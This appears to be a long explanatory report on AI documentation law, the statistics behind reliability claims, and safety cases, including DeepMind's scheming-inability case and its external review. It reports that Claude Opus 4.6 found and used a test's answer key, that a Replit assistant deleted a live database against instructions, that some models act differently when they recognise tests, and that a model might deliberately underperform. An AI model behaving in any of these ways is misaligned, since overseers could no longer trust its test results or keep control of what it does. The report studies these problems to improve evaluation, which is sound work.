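Neither state requires a company to explain how to use its model well. A developer could comply with both laws and still publish a terrible manual, leaving customers to complain or switch products. Legislators may reasonably have left this to the market, because customers notice a bad manual quickly.

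### Federal purchasing

The US government draws the same distinction when it buys AI. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, instructs federal agencies to request four things from anyone selling them a large language model:

- an acceptable use policy
- model, system or data cards
- resources for end users, such as tutorials and developer guides
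- a way for users to send feedback

The cards and the user resources are separate items, so a vendor can't offer a good developer guide in place of a card.

Unlike the state legislators, OMB was concerned with political bias and untruthful output. Its memo implements a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI", and agencies use the documents to check that a model is truthful and politically neutral. If the basic documents aren't enough, an agency can request the methods and results of bias tests, the instructions the vendor gives the model, and changes the vendor made to satisfy foreign regulators. But where practicable, agencies should avoid forcing vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. The memo does not apply to national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

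### What the provider knows, and what it costs to write down

Regulators want safety documentation partly because the provider knows more about its model than anyone else. It chose the data, ran the tests and saw the failures. The AI Act explains, in a recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces beside Annex XI, that downstream companies need to understand a model well to build on it and meet their own legal duties. California's SB 53 notes that companies study the effects of their technology internally, and that more access to this information would increase public trust. The major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but according to SB 53, not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

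Companies object to the cost. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000, and that verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. The total is between 5 and 9 percent of the system's value. The estimate covers all the requirements for the system, not just the documents. A company that sells many copies can spread the cost more easily than a start-up with two customers. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment only gave the EU more time.

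Under the amendment's revised Article 11, small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, can use a simplified form for the technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept it. This should save time on writing, but most of the work in a good file is probably the testing, which a shorter form doesn't reduce. Providers that share what they know also save buyers work, because otherwise each buyer has to repeat the tests or go without them.

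The objection is much weaker against SB 53, because the law's most expensive duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, and most of those companies already publish system cards.

### Harm to other people, and box-ticking

The people a product harms are often not its buyers, so the AI Act requires providers to consider risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whether or not they are customers. Authorities check the technical documentation partly on behalf of people who will never see it.

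A completed file may still not protect those people, because a company can fill in every heading with vague statements and an official can tick each one off. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) found that there were still few concrete ways to turn the Act's broad requirements into practical checks, and it proposes a set of its own. It also reports that EU countries are unevenly prepared, so a weak file might pass in one country and fail in another.

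Annex IV partly answers this objection because it requires test logs and signed reports as well as descriptions. A vague claim is easier to spot when the results must accompany it. For general-purpose models, the AI Office can also evaluate the model itself. But the law sets no minimum accuracy for hiring tools, and most of the standards that might help are unfinished. SB 53 is more vulnerable to box-ticking because it requires large developers to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and publish summaries of the results. A developer with undemanding thresholds could comply easily.

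### Records that investigators can check

Dated records let investigators find out what a company knew before an accident. Congressional staff used such records to reconstruct Boeing's decisions about MCAS. The European Commission's *Recital 71* gives traceability as a reason for technical documentation, along with checking compliance and monitoring systems after release. The signatures Annex IV requires on test reports also identify who can answer questions about them.

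Such records can contain sensitive details, so the EU limits who receives them and requires recipients to keep them confidential. In California and New York, a developer can redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

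These protections also stop the public from checking most of what the authorities receive. SB 53 exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on incidents, but with the details anonymised and combined. New York's equivalent starts a year later. Confidentiality is justified for a working attack method, but readers of a combined total won't be able to tell which company had the incidents or whether it fixed the cause. Checking that depends on officials who have the time and skill to read the original reports.

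### Punishing false statements

Requiring a company to put its claims in writing lets the state punish it for lying. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, and it bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Without this exemption, it could be risky for a company to publicly correct an honest mistake like Anthropic's about its training data for the visual puzzles if the mistake concerned a catastrophic danger.

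The fines are small for companies of this size. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company liable for it. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. An EU fine of 3 percent of turnover would be $15 million for a company with $500 million in revenue, and far more for the largest providers. California's penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that lied about catastrophic risk would break SB 53 without facing a fine under it.

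A company might respond by disclosing as little as possible. Failing to publish a required document is also a violation, but neither state specifies how long or detailed a summary of a risk assessment must be. New York lets its new office add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, so officials there could demand more detail if the first summaries are too thin. SB 53 gives California's officials no similar power, so they would have to ask the legislature to change the law.

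## What evidence would justify a claim that an AI system is reliable?

A state can punish a false reliability claim only if someone can tell what would make it false. "Our system is 99 percent reliable" is too vague to check, because it leaves open what counts as a failure and where the company measured the rate. Pan, Hong and Xie argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to state an accuracy level, but a hospital can't do much with that number without all three.

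### The three requirements

How testers define failure determines what they count. Suppose a patient mentions that she stopped taking a drug because it gave her a rash, and a program that writes clinical notes records an allergy. One doctor might accept this inference while another calls it an invention. Abridge, a company that makes such a program, acknowledges that many statements lie on the boundary of "reasonable inferences".

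Disagreements between evaluators can change a result a good deal. *CARE* (2026) presents a tool that flags doubtful sentences and important omissions in medical summaries. On the same set of about 15 short notes, the tool's error score for omissions was 6.7 percent when one clinician decided which omissions were important, and 21.0 percent when another did. Both figures are imprecise because the set was so small.

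Pan and colleagues also count some cases with a correct final answer as failures, such as when the system takes an unauthorised action or its reasoning doesn't support its conclusion. They count it as a success when a system notices that it lacks information and passes the case to a person. That seems right, but a system that passed every case to a person would then have a perfect record, so a claim of reliability should also include how often the system does this.

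Evidence that an AI system is reliable comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards. It remains valid only while the operating conditions stay materially the same. These conditions are the users, inputs, tools and settings that the claim of reliability is meant to cover.

It is unclear whether anyone can meet all three requirements for a general-purpose agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may encounter almost any website, tool or instruction, so there is no fixed set of demands over which to calculate a failure rate. The paper offers measurements to use in the meantime. The three requirements are achievable for a program that only summarises hospital records, because its job is much narrower.

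### Reliable, capable and safe

An AI system is capable if it can do a task, and reliable if it does the task consistently under the stated conditions. It is safe if it keeps harm to an acceptable level, including when it fails.

Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's customer service agent that receives the same refund request five times, approving it three times and refusing it twice. The agent can give the right answer, whichever that is, but customers can't count on getting it. By contrast, a simple program that copies a patient's date of birth from one form to another can do very little, but may do it correctly every time.

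Reliability can also make a system more dangerous. Mythos 5.1 turns browser crashes into working attacks 98 percent of the time, which is a good reason to restrict who can use it.

Two systems with the same failure rate can differ greatly in safety. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that each complete 80 percent of their tasks. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. In a real case of the second kind, an AI assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

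One common measure of risk multiplies the probability of a violation by its average severity, but an average can hide a rare disaster among many harmless violations. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and report it separately, so that an agent can't make up for an occasional catastrophe by being consistent the rest of the time.

### The Pieces Technologies case

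Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 and a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent, which is the same rate. At least four major Texas hospitals used the software and gave the company patient data in real time.

Texas investigated the figures and announced an agreement with the company on 18 September 2024. The Texas Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement...* (2024), refers to allegations of false and misleading statements. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports a more cautious finding by the state, that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived hospitals".

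The agreement is an "assurance of voluntary compliance" and carries no financial penalty. Pieces must explain more clearly how it describes its products' performance, and tell customers how to use the products and how the products could cause harm. It also agreed to make sure that hospital staff know how far to rely on its products. The agreement lasts five years, though the state can end it after one year on request.

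Pieces denied any wrongdoing and disputed the state's account. It told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*, that it "believes strongly that it has accurately set forth its hallucination rate". In Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company said that the agreement doesn't mention the safety of its products and that there is no evidence the public interest was ever at risk. In its view, the agreement concerns only how it reported hallucination rates under its own severity scale, and the industry has no shared scale for errors in hospital summaries.

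The state alleged that the advertised rate was wrong, the company denied it, and the settlement doesn't establish who was right. But the company's point about the missing scale also counts against its advertisement. If Pieces alone defines "severe", a hospital can't tell from the rate which errors the company left out. The advertised rate also has no unit. If it is per sentence and a summary has 20 sentences, the rate per summary could be 20 times higher. And a hallucination is something the model made up, so omitting a dangerous allergy from a summary might not count.

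When Pieces Technologies (2023) announced its millionth summary, it put the severe hallucination rate at less than 0.1 percent, which is 100 times the later ceiling of 0.001 percent. Both claims could be true, since the software may have improved and a rate below 0.001 percent is also below 0.1 percent. But the later claim needs about 100 times as much evidence.

### How many summaries someone would have to check

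Suppose each summary has the same probability *p* of containing a severe error, independently of the others. The probability that *n* summaries contain none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If testers check *n* summaries and find no severe errors, the usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this result would occur only 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

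Showing with 95% confidence that an AI system makes fewer than 1 error per 100,000 outputs requires checking about 300,000 outputs and finding no errors. The number rises if the checkers find an error or tend to miss some.

| Severe errors found | Share of severe errors that checkers catch | Summaries needed to support "below 1 per 100,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 300,000 |
| 1 | All | 474,000 |
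| 2 | All | 630,000 |
| 0 | 80 percent | 375,000 |
| 1 | 80 percent | 593,000 |

A clinician who spent five minutes comparing each summary with the patient's record would need 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work, to check 300,000 summaries. A smaller check supports only a weaker claim. If a company checked 3,000 summaries and found no severe errors, it could claim a severe error rate below 0.1 percent, as Pieces did in 2023. If it checked 1,000 and found none, it could claim a rate below 0.3 percent.

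The system's true rate of severe errors would also need to be well below the claimed limit for it to be likely to pass the test. If the true rate were exactly 1 per 100,000, the system would have only a 5 percent chance of getting through 300,000 summaries without a severe error. Even at 1 per million, it would fail about a quarter of the time.

Software could reduce the work by picking out doubtful sentences for clinicians to read. The tool in *CARE* flagged 73 of the 83 sentences that clinicians had identified as hallucinated, or 88 percent. At that rate, a company would need to find no severe errors in about 341,000 summaries, but clinicians would read only the flagged sentences. But the 83 sentences included hallucinations of every severity, so the company would first have to measure what share of severe ones the tool catches.

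The assumption that errors are independent is probably too generous. By its millionth summary, Pieces had covered a little over 72,000 patients, or about 14 summaries each. If the software misreads a patient's history in one summary, it may well repeat the mistake in the next. At that ratio, 300,000 summaries would cover only about 22,000 patients. In the worst case, where all of a patient's summaries are right or wrong together, finding no errors would support a claimed error rate of only about 14 per 100,000.

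Pieces later said it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. If 1 in 100,000 contained a severe error, that would be about 54 summaries. Whether that is acceptable depends on what "severe" means and how often doctors notice the error before acting on it. The 5.4 million summaries are evidence for the error rate only if someone checked them, since a summary with an unnoticed error looks the same as a correct one.

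### Why averages mislead

Even an accurate failure rate can leave out how the failures are distributed. Rabanser and colleagues measure this with a score for outcome consistency. They run each task several times, calculate the share of runs that succeed, *p*ₜ, and average the result of a simple formula over all *T* tasks:

C = (1/*T*) × Σ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

A task that the agent always completes scores (2 × 1 − 1)² = 1. A task it never completes also scores 1, because the outcome is equally predictable. A task it completes in three of five runs scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04.

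Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times. One always completes the same six tasks and fails the other four, so its accuracy is 60 percent and its consistency is 1. The other completes every task three times out of five, so its accuracy is also 60 percent, but its consistency is 0.04. A company could give the first agent the six tasks it can do and keep the other four for its staff, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work.

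The score can be too high when there are few runs. An agent whose successes were as random as coin tosses would average about 0.2 over five runs instead of zero, because a short series of tosses often comes out uneven by chance. A high score also doesn't show that an agent succeeds at its tasks, since one that failed every task would score a perfect 1.

Consistency is one of the framework's four dimensions. Robustness is how well an agent keeps working when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user words the request differently. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often the agent breaks its rules and how much harm follows.

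Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Rabanser's team ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and deliberately made tools fail.

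Accuracy rose steadily across the two years of models, but reliability rose much less, improving moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when a user reworded the request. Newer models broke the rules less often and were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at predicting which tasks they would fail.

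The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it doesn't cover the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models or newer Claude models such as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. *EarthRecord* (2026) includes some of these newer models in a test of how well AI agents answer questions about changes in land from satellite images. Each model answered 226 questions three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions, wrong all three times on 20, and inconsistent on 13. GPT-6 Luna was inconsistent on 100. The consistency formula gives about 0.95 for Opus 5.5 and 0.61 for Luna. These scores aren't comparable with those from GAIA or τ-bench, because the tasks and the number of runs differ, but they suggest that the best new models can be quite consistent on some work.

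*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Sixteen of the models came out after the researchers had finished collecting the questions. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used the results to calculate how often it would get 16 answers in a row right, four for each question in a group.

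| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try but averaged 86 percent when all 16 answers had to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 grows from less than 7 points on the first measure to more than 29 on the second.

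If Astra's errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 right only about 70 percent of the time (0.978 to the 16th power). It did much better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions it nearly always got wrong. Those errors are easier to plan for if someone has found the questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it sometimes got right.

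The 86 percent does not estimate reliability in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, which concentrates the exam on weak spots. The exam also counts refusals as failures, which lowered Opus 5.5's score by about four points. People got 90.8 percent right on a single try at one question from each group, and nobody tested whether they could get all 16 right. The exam is stronger evidence about the gap between the two columns, and a company that published only the first column would hide that gap.

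A model that is always right is also always consistent, so one could argue that reliability will follow automatically as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Astra's results give the argument some support, because the most accurate model on the exam was also the most reliable. But that model still failed to get all 16 right about 1 time in 13, on questions that most people can answer in a minute or two.

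### Different uses, attackers and updates

A sample can support a claim only about the conditions it came from. Suppose a summariser makes 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries on general wards and 20 per 100,000 in intensive care. If 5 percent of the test summaries came from intensive care, the measured rate would be about 2 per 100,000. At a hospital where 40 percent of summaries came from intensive care, the same software's error rate would be nearly 9 per 100,000.

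The company can still claim a separate rate for each kind of ward it tested, but it has to collect new evidence for a new kind. The tool in *CARE* also became less reliable when its developers moved it to a different kind of document without recalibrating it.

Engineers can deliberately test difficult cases, such as contradictory records or failed connections. Pan and colleagues recommend this because random tests may seldom reach the conditions that cause the worst failures. Such tests are good for finding faults and checking whether the system recovers from them. But the failure rate on cases chosen for their difficulty doesn't measure how often the system fails in ordinary use.

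Failure rates are harder to apply to attackers, because they don't choose their inputs at random. If one odd phrase in a medical record makes the software write something dangerous, testers might check 300,000 ordinary records and never find it. An attacker who discovered the phrase could put it in a document and cause the failure every time. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their measurements. A company can report who tried to break the system, with what skill, access and time, and what they achieved, as Anthropic did with the 74 hours that Trajectory Labs spent on Fable 5.1. That evidence supports a claim about how much effort an attack takes, but it can't be converted into a number of failures per 100,000 uses.

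Updates can make good evidence out of date. Pan and colleagues hold that results must come from the exact configuration in use, and that a company should record any change to the model, its instructions or its tools and retest whatever the change affects. If every small change reset the count to zero, few companies would reach 300,000. Retesting only the affected parts is more practical, but these can be hard to identify in a language model, since a new sentence in its instructions might alter its answers on almost any subject. The safest claim refers to a dated version. A company can add that a later version did equally well on a smaller set of tests, as long as it gives the size of that set.

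### Models that recognise a test

People who rely on test results assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. A machine part can't change its behavior because it is being tested, but a language model can respond to signs that it is in a test. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, working on a web research test called BrowseComp, had guessed from the style of the questions which test it was taking, then found the answer key and used it. This differs from contamination, in which the answers appear in a model's training data, because the model found the answers during the test.

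*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic used a tool for interpreting a model's internal activity and found signs that the model recognized a test in about 26 percent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. It found such signs in 16 percent of cases in a test of destructive coding and under 1 percent of real conversations that users had agreed to share. In one alignment evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 said it might be in a test in about 9 percent of transcripts, so a company that looked only for such remarks could underestimate how often models recognize tests.

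Recognising a test can change what a model does, though it doesn't necessarily. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, found that a model took more covert actions when they suppressed its reasoning about whether it was being tested, and fewer when they added such reasoning.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions like real use. In their example, a model schemes in 5 percent of tests, and its developer wants to claim that it schemes in no more than 10 percent of real cases. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the model schemes in 25 percent of real cases, so the claim is false even though the rate in tests was below 10 percent.

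More testing of the same kind would not reveal whether a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. For example, one imaginary model might always behave well in tests and never in real use, while another behaves well half the time in both. Averaged over equal numbers of test-like and realistic cases, both models score 50 percent. The difference appears only when results for the two conditions are compared separately.

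Test results support some claims about a model better than others. If a model did something dangerous in a test, the developer can still claim that the model is capable of it. If there is good reason to think that the test made bad behaviour more likely than real use does, the test result is still an upper limit on how often that behaviour occurs in real use. A claim that a model rarely deceives people is much weaker, because a model might suppress deception when it recognises a test. The developer then needs evidence from realistic conditions or has to limit the claim to the test. For a hospital summariser, clinicians can provide this evidence by checking a random sample of summaries that the software has already written for real patients.

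### Failures too rare to observe

Some failures would be so serious that even 1 per 100,000 is too many. The American aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To demonstrate that rate by testing, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without such an error, which would take a thousand machines running day and night more than 340 years.

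Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing can't establish the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar view the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They also found that other evidence, such as a careful development process or a good record with earlier products, could add only limited confidence.

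A company can estimate a system's error rate by multiplying the failure rates of its parts only if those parts fail independently. Suppose a summariser makes a severe error in 1 of 1,000 summaries, and a second model that checks its work misses 1 error in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, a severe error will get through in 1 of 100,000 summaries, and the company could establish this by testing each model on a few thousand cases. But if both models misread the same unusual abbreviation, the checker will approve the errors it is there to catch, and the true rate could be close to 1 per 1,000. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to combining several versions of a program.

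There is good reason to expect language models to fail on the same cases. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Using a different company's model as the checker may not prevent this. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from three companies, and 15 made mistakes on one question about the position of objects, though the models did much better on the three other versions of the question. To claim the multiplied rate, a company would have to test the writer and checker together on the same cases, and would still need 300,000 summaries.

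For very rare failures, a company can claim the lowest rate that its tests support and separately describe what it has done to prevent them. For example, the software could copy the allergy list directly from the patient's record instead of letting the model write it, so the model couldn't invent an entry. This is a reason to expect fewer errors, and engineers can check that the copying works, but it doesn't show how often other failures might occur.

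### A hospital claim that could be defended

A company in the position of Pieces could replace "less than 1 per 100,000" with a statement like this one, in which all the details are invented:

> From March to August 2026, version 4.2 wrote summaries for adults on the general wards of four named hospitals. We chose 20,000 patients at random and one summary for each. Clinicians compared each summary, as the software first wrote it, with the patient's full record. They looked for severe errors, meaning invented, incorrect or missing information that could lead to death or lasting injury if a doctor relied on it. They found none. In a separate trial, they caught 80 percent of the severe errors we had planted. We are 95 percent confident that the rate of severe errors was below 19 per 100,000 summaries. This figure does not cover children, intensive care, records that someone has tampered with,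 or later versions.

The bound comes from the same formula, with the sample reduced to allow for missed errors, which gives 3 ÷ (0.8 × 20,000), or about 19 per 100,000. Because the sample has one summary per patient, a mistake repeated from day to day doesn't distort the count. The definition includes omissions, so a missing allergy would count as an error. The clinicians checked the summaries as the software first wrote them, because a rate measured after doctors' corrections would partly reflect the doctors' work.

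The 80 percent detection rate is the weakest part, because planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. If the clinicians caught only half of the real errors, the bound would rise to 30 per 100,000. The company could ask other clinicians to recheck some of the summaries and see what the first group missed.

A bound of 19 per 100,000 would allow for about 1,000 severe errors in 5.4 million summaries, compared with the advertised 54. The true rate might be far lower, and the company could show this by checking more summaries. To lower the bound to 1 per 100,000, it would have to check 375,000 patients' summaries on the same terms without finding a severe error. It would also need new evidence whenever an update changed how the software writes summaries.

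## How does a safety case argue from test results to "safe enough"?

The invented hospital statement ends with a rate of fewer than 19 severe errors per 100,000 summaries, but a hospital can't decide from that alone whether to use the software. Someone has to add that doctors will notice most of the errors before acting on them, that the remaining harm is acceptable, and that next month's patients will resemble those in the test. None of these claims is a test result, and any could be wrong.

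A developer that publishes only test results leaves readers to decide what the results show about safety, and readers may reach different conclusions. Suppose a model fails a hard hacking test. Of three readers who accept the score, one might conclude that the model can't hack, another might suspect that the testers gave it poor tools, and a third might think the test was too unlike real hacking to show anything. To argue usefully with the developer, they need to know what it concludes from the score, why, and what it assumes.

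### The parts of a safety case

A safety case sets out this reasoning as a structured, written argument backed by evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to British nuclear regulation, where it formally began in 1965. Safety cases suit regulators who set a goal and leave each operator to show how its own plant meets it, instead of writing one set of rules for every plant. The method later spread to offshore oil, aircraft, cars and healthcare, and AI companies and researchers began using it widely in 2024.

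The table applies the usual parts to the hospital software.

| Part | What it contains | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The conclusion, with the system, use and setting it covers | Version 4.2 is safe enough to summarise records for adults on the general wards of four named hospitals |
| Sub-claims | Smaller claims that together support the top claim | Severe errors are rare, and doctors notice most of them in time |
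| Evidence | Test results, records and analyses | The clinicians' check of 20,000 summaries, and a trial of how often doctors notice errors |
| Assumptions | What the authors take as true without showing it | Future patients will resemble those in the sample |
| Defeaters | Doubts that would defeat the argument if they proved correct | The planted errors may have been easier to spot than real ones |

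Safety case authors also have to explain why each piece of evidence supports its claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example of an AI safety case for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Without an explanation of the link, a reader who doubts the claim can't tell whether to question the tests or the conclusion drawn from them.

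A safety case also needs a standard for "safe enough". British safety regulation uses "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that whoever is responsible for a risk keeps reducing it until the cost of the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement, and then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues think this could help with AI, where the more common method of multiplying a harm's probability by its severity can fail. If the possible harm is human extinction, its severity looks infinite, so the product does too, however small the probability. The British principle avoids that result, although someone still has to judge which costs are disproportionate.

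### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model it has since replaced. It addressed scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the abilities to cause severe harm even if its goals were bad, rather than trying to prove that its goals were good, which is harder. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes and assesses this argument.

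The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs two abilities together: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and of the setting it runs in.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The first premise is that the model can cause severe harm only if it has both enough stealth and enough situational awareness. The second is that it lacks at least one of them. It follows that the model cannot cause severe harm.

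This form of argument is valid, so the conclusion must be true if both premises are. The probability that the conclusion is false is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. If DeepMind were 95 percent sure of each premise, it could be at least 90 percent sure of the conclusion. Testing Gemini more thoroughly could raise confidence in the second premise, but it would do little to support the first, which is a general claim about what severe harm requires.

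For the first premise, DeepMind cited expert consensus that a harmful model would need situational awareness. To show that it would also need stealth, DeepMind argued that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. For the second premise, DeepMind gave Gemini five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded from the poor results that the model lacked both abilities.

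### The external review of April 2026

The six members of Barrett's team each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Between them they had expertise in safety engineering, AI governance and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the team otherwise relied on published documents. They looked for reasons why the system might not be safe to deploy, to counter the bias of authors who want their own case to succeed.

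They praised DeepMind for being unusually open about its reasoning and some of the safety case's weaknesses. But they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it as research. They assessed the case by the standard for a release decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant it only as research.

Several important terms had no precise definition, including "severe harm", "top human-level stealth" and "basic situational awareness". In another paper, DeepMind had left society to decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. DeepMind could reasonably leave the wider question to society, but it still needed a working definition, because readers with different thresholds would be assessing different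 claims.

DeepMind also did not define the system that the case covered. "AI model" could mean the language model alone, or the model with its memory, its tools and the software that directs its work. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The scope matters because DeepMind mainly tested the model by itself, and a company that gives a model memory and access to its files may also give it information it lacked in the tests.

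The case had no proper expiry condition. DeepMind expected it to hold for the model's "immediate successors" within four months, but did not name any measurable change that would invalidate it sooner. This is a serious gap because the case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, and AI companies are working to improve some of them. Planning and awareness of its surroundings, for example, make a model more useful to customers.

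Barrett's team challenged the first premise with two accidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In each case, a single change got through ordinary controls without anyone needing exceptional stealth, although DeepMind's argument assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

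Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so it is a weaker example than it looks. The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike events were also both accidents, while most of DeepMind's paper is about scheming. But the top claim in DeepMind's diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", is not limited to scheming. CrowdStrike is a good counter-example to the reasoning behind that claim. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim about scheming, but it still shows that ordinary oversight can fail to stop a very harmful change. DeepMind offered only a short analogy, and no worked examples, to show that oversight would be enough.

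The reviewers also argue that a model with only one of the two abilities might sometimes cause severe harm. If they are right, the first premise should be *H* → (*S* ∨ *A*), with "or" in place of "and". DeepMind would then have to show that Gemini lacked both abilities, whereas under the original premise the case could still hold if only one set of tests failed.

The reviewers asked whether each test result would be more likely if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without situational awareness fails a test 95 percent of the time, while a model that has it fails 60 percent of the time because it is clumsy with the tools. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks situational awareness by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6. Nine independent failures would multiply the odds by about 63. But nine of DeepMind's eleven awareness tests were variations on one puzzle,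 so a model that was clumsy with that puzzle might fail all nine for the same reason, and the nine failures together could provide little more evidence than one.

Barrett's team gave no numerical estimates of its own because it thought they would be too subjective. It judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did not reliably show these abilities in DeepMind's tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. DeepMind had also not ruled out that the model deliberately did badly. Even excellent results of this kind could not establish the one-in-a-billion failure rates that safety engineers want for the most dangerous systems, since that would take billions of trials.

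The reviewers showed that DeepMind had not yet established its conclusion as strongly as it had stated it. They did not claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and none of this shows that it was.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Barrett's team had little access to DeepMind's private evidence. METR, the non-profit that tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, has seen much more of Anthropic's. It reviewed three of Anthropic's safety arguments between October 2025 and May 2026, and agreed with the main conclusion each time but became more critical of the reasoning.

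Anthropic (2025) published the first report, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, as practice for possible future duties under its own safety policy. The report concluded that the risk of the models taking misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". The argument relied on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

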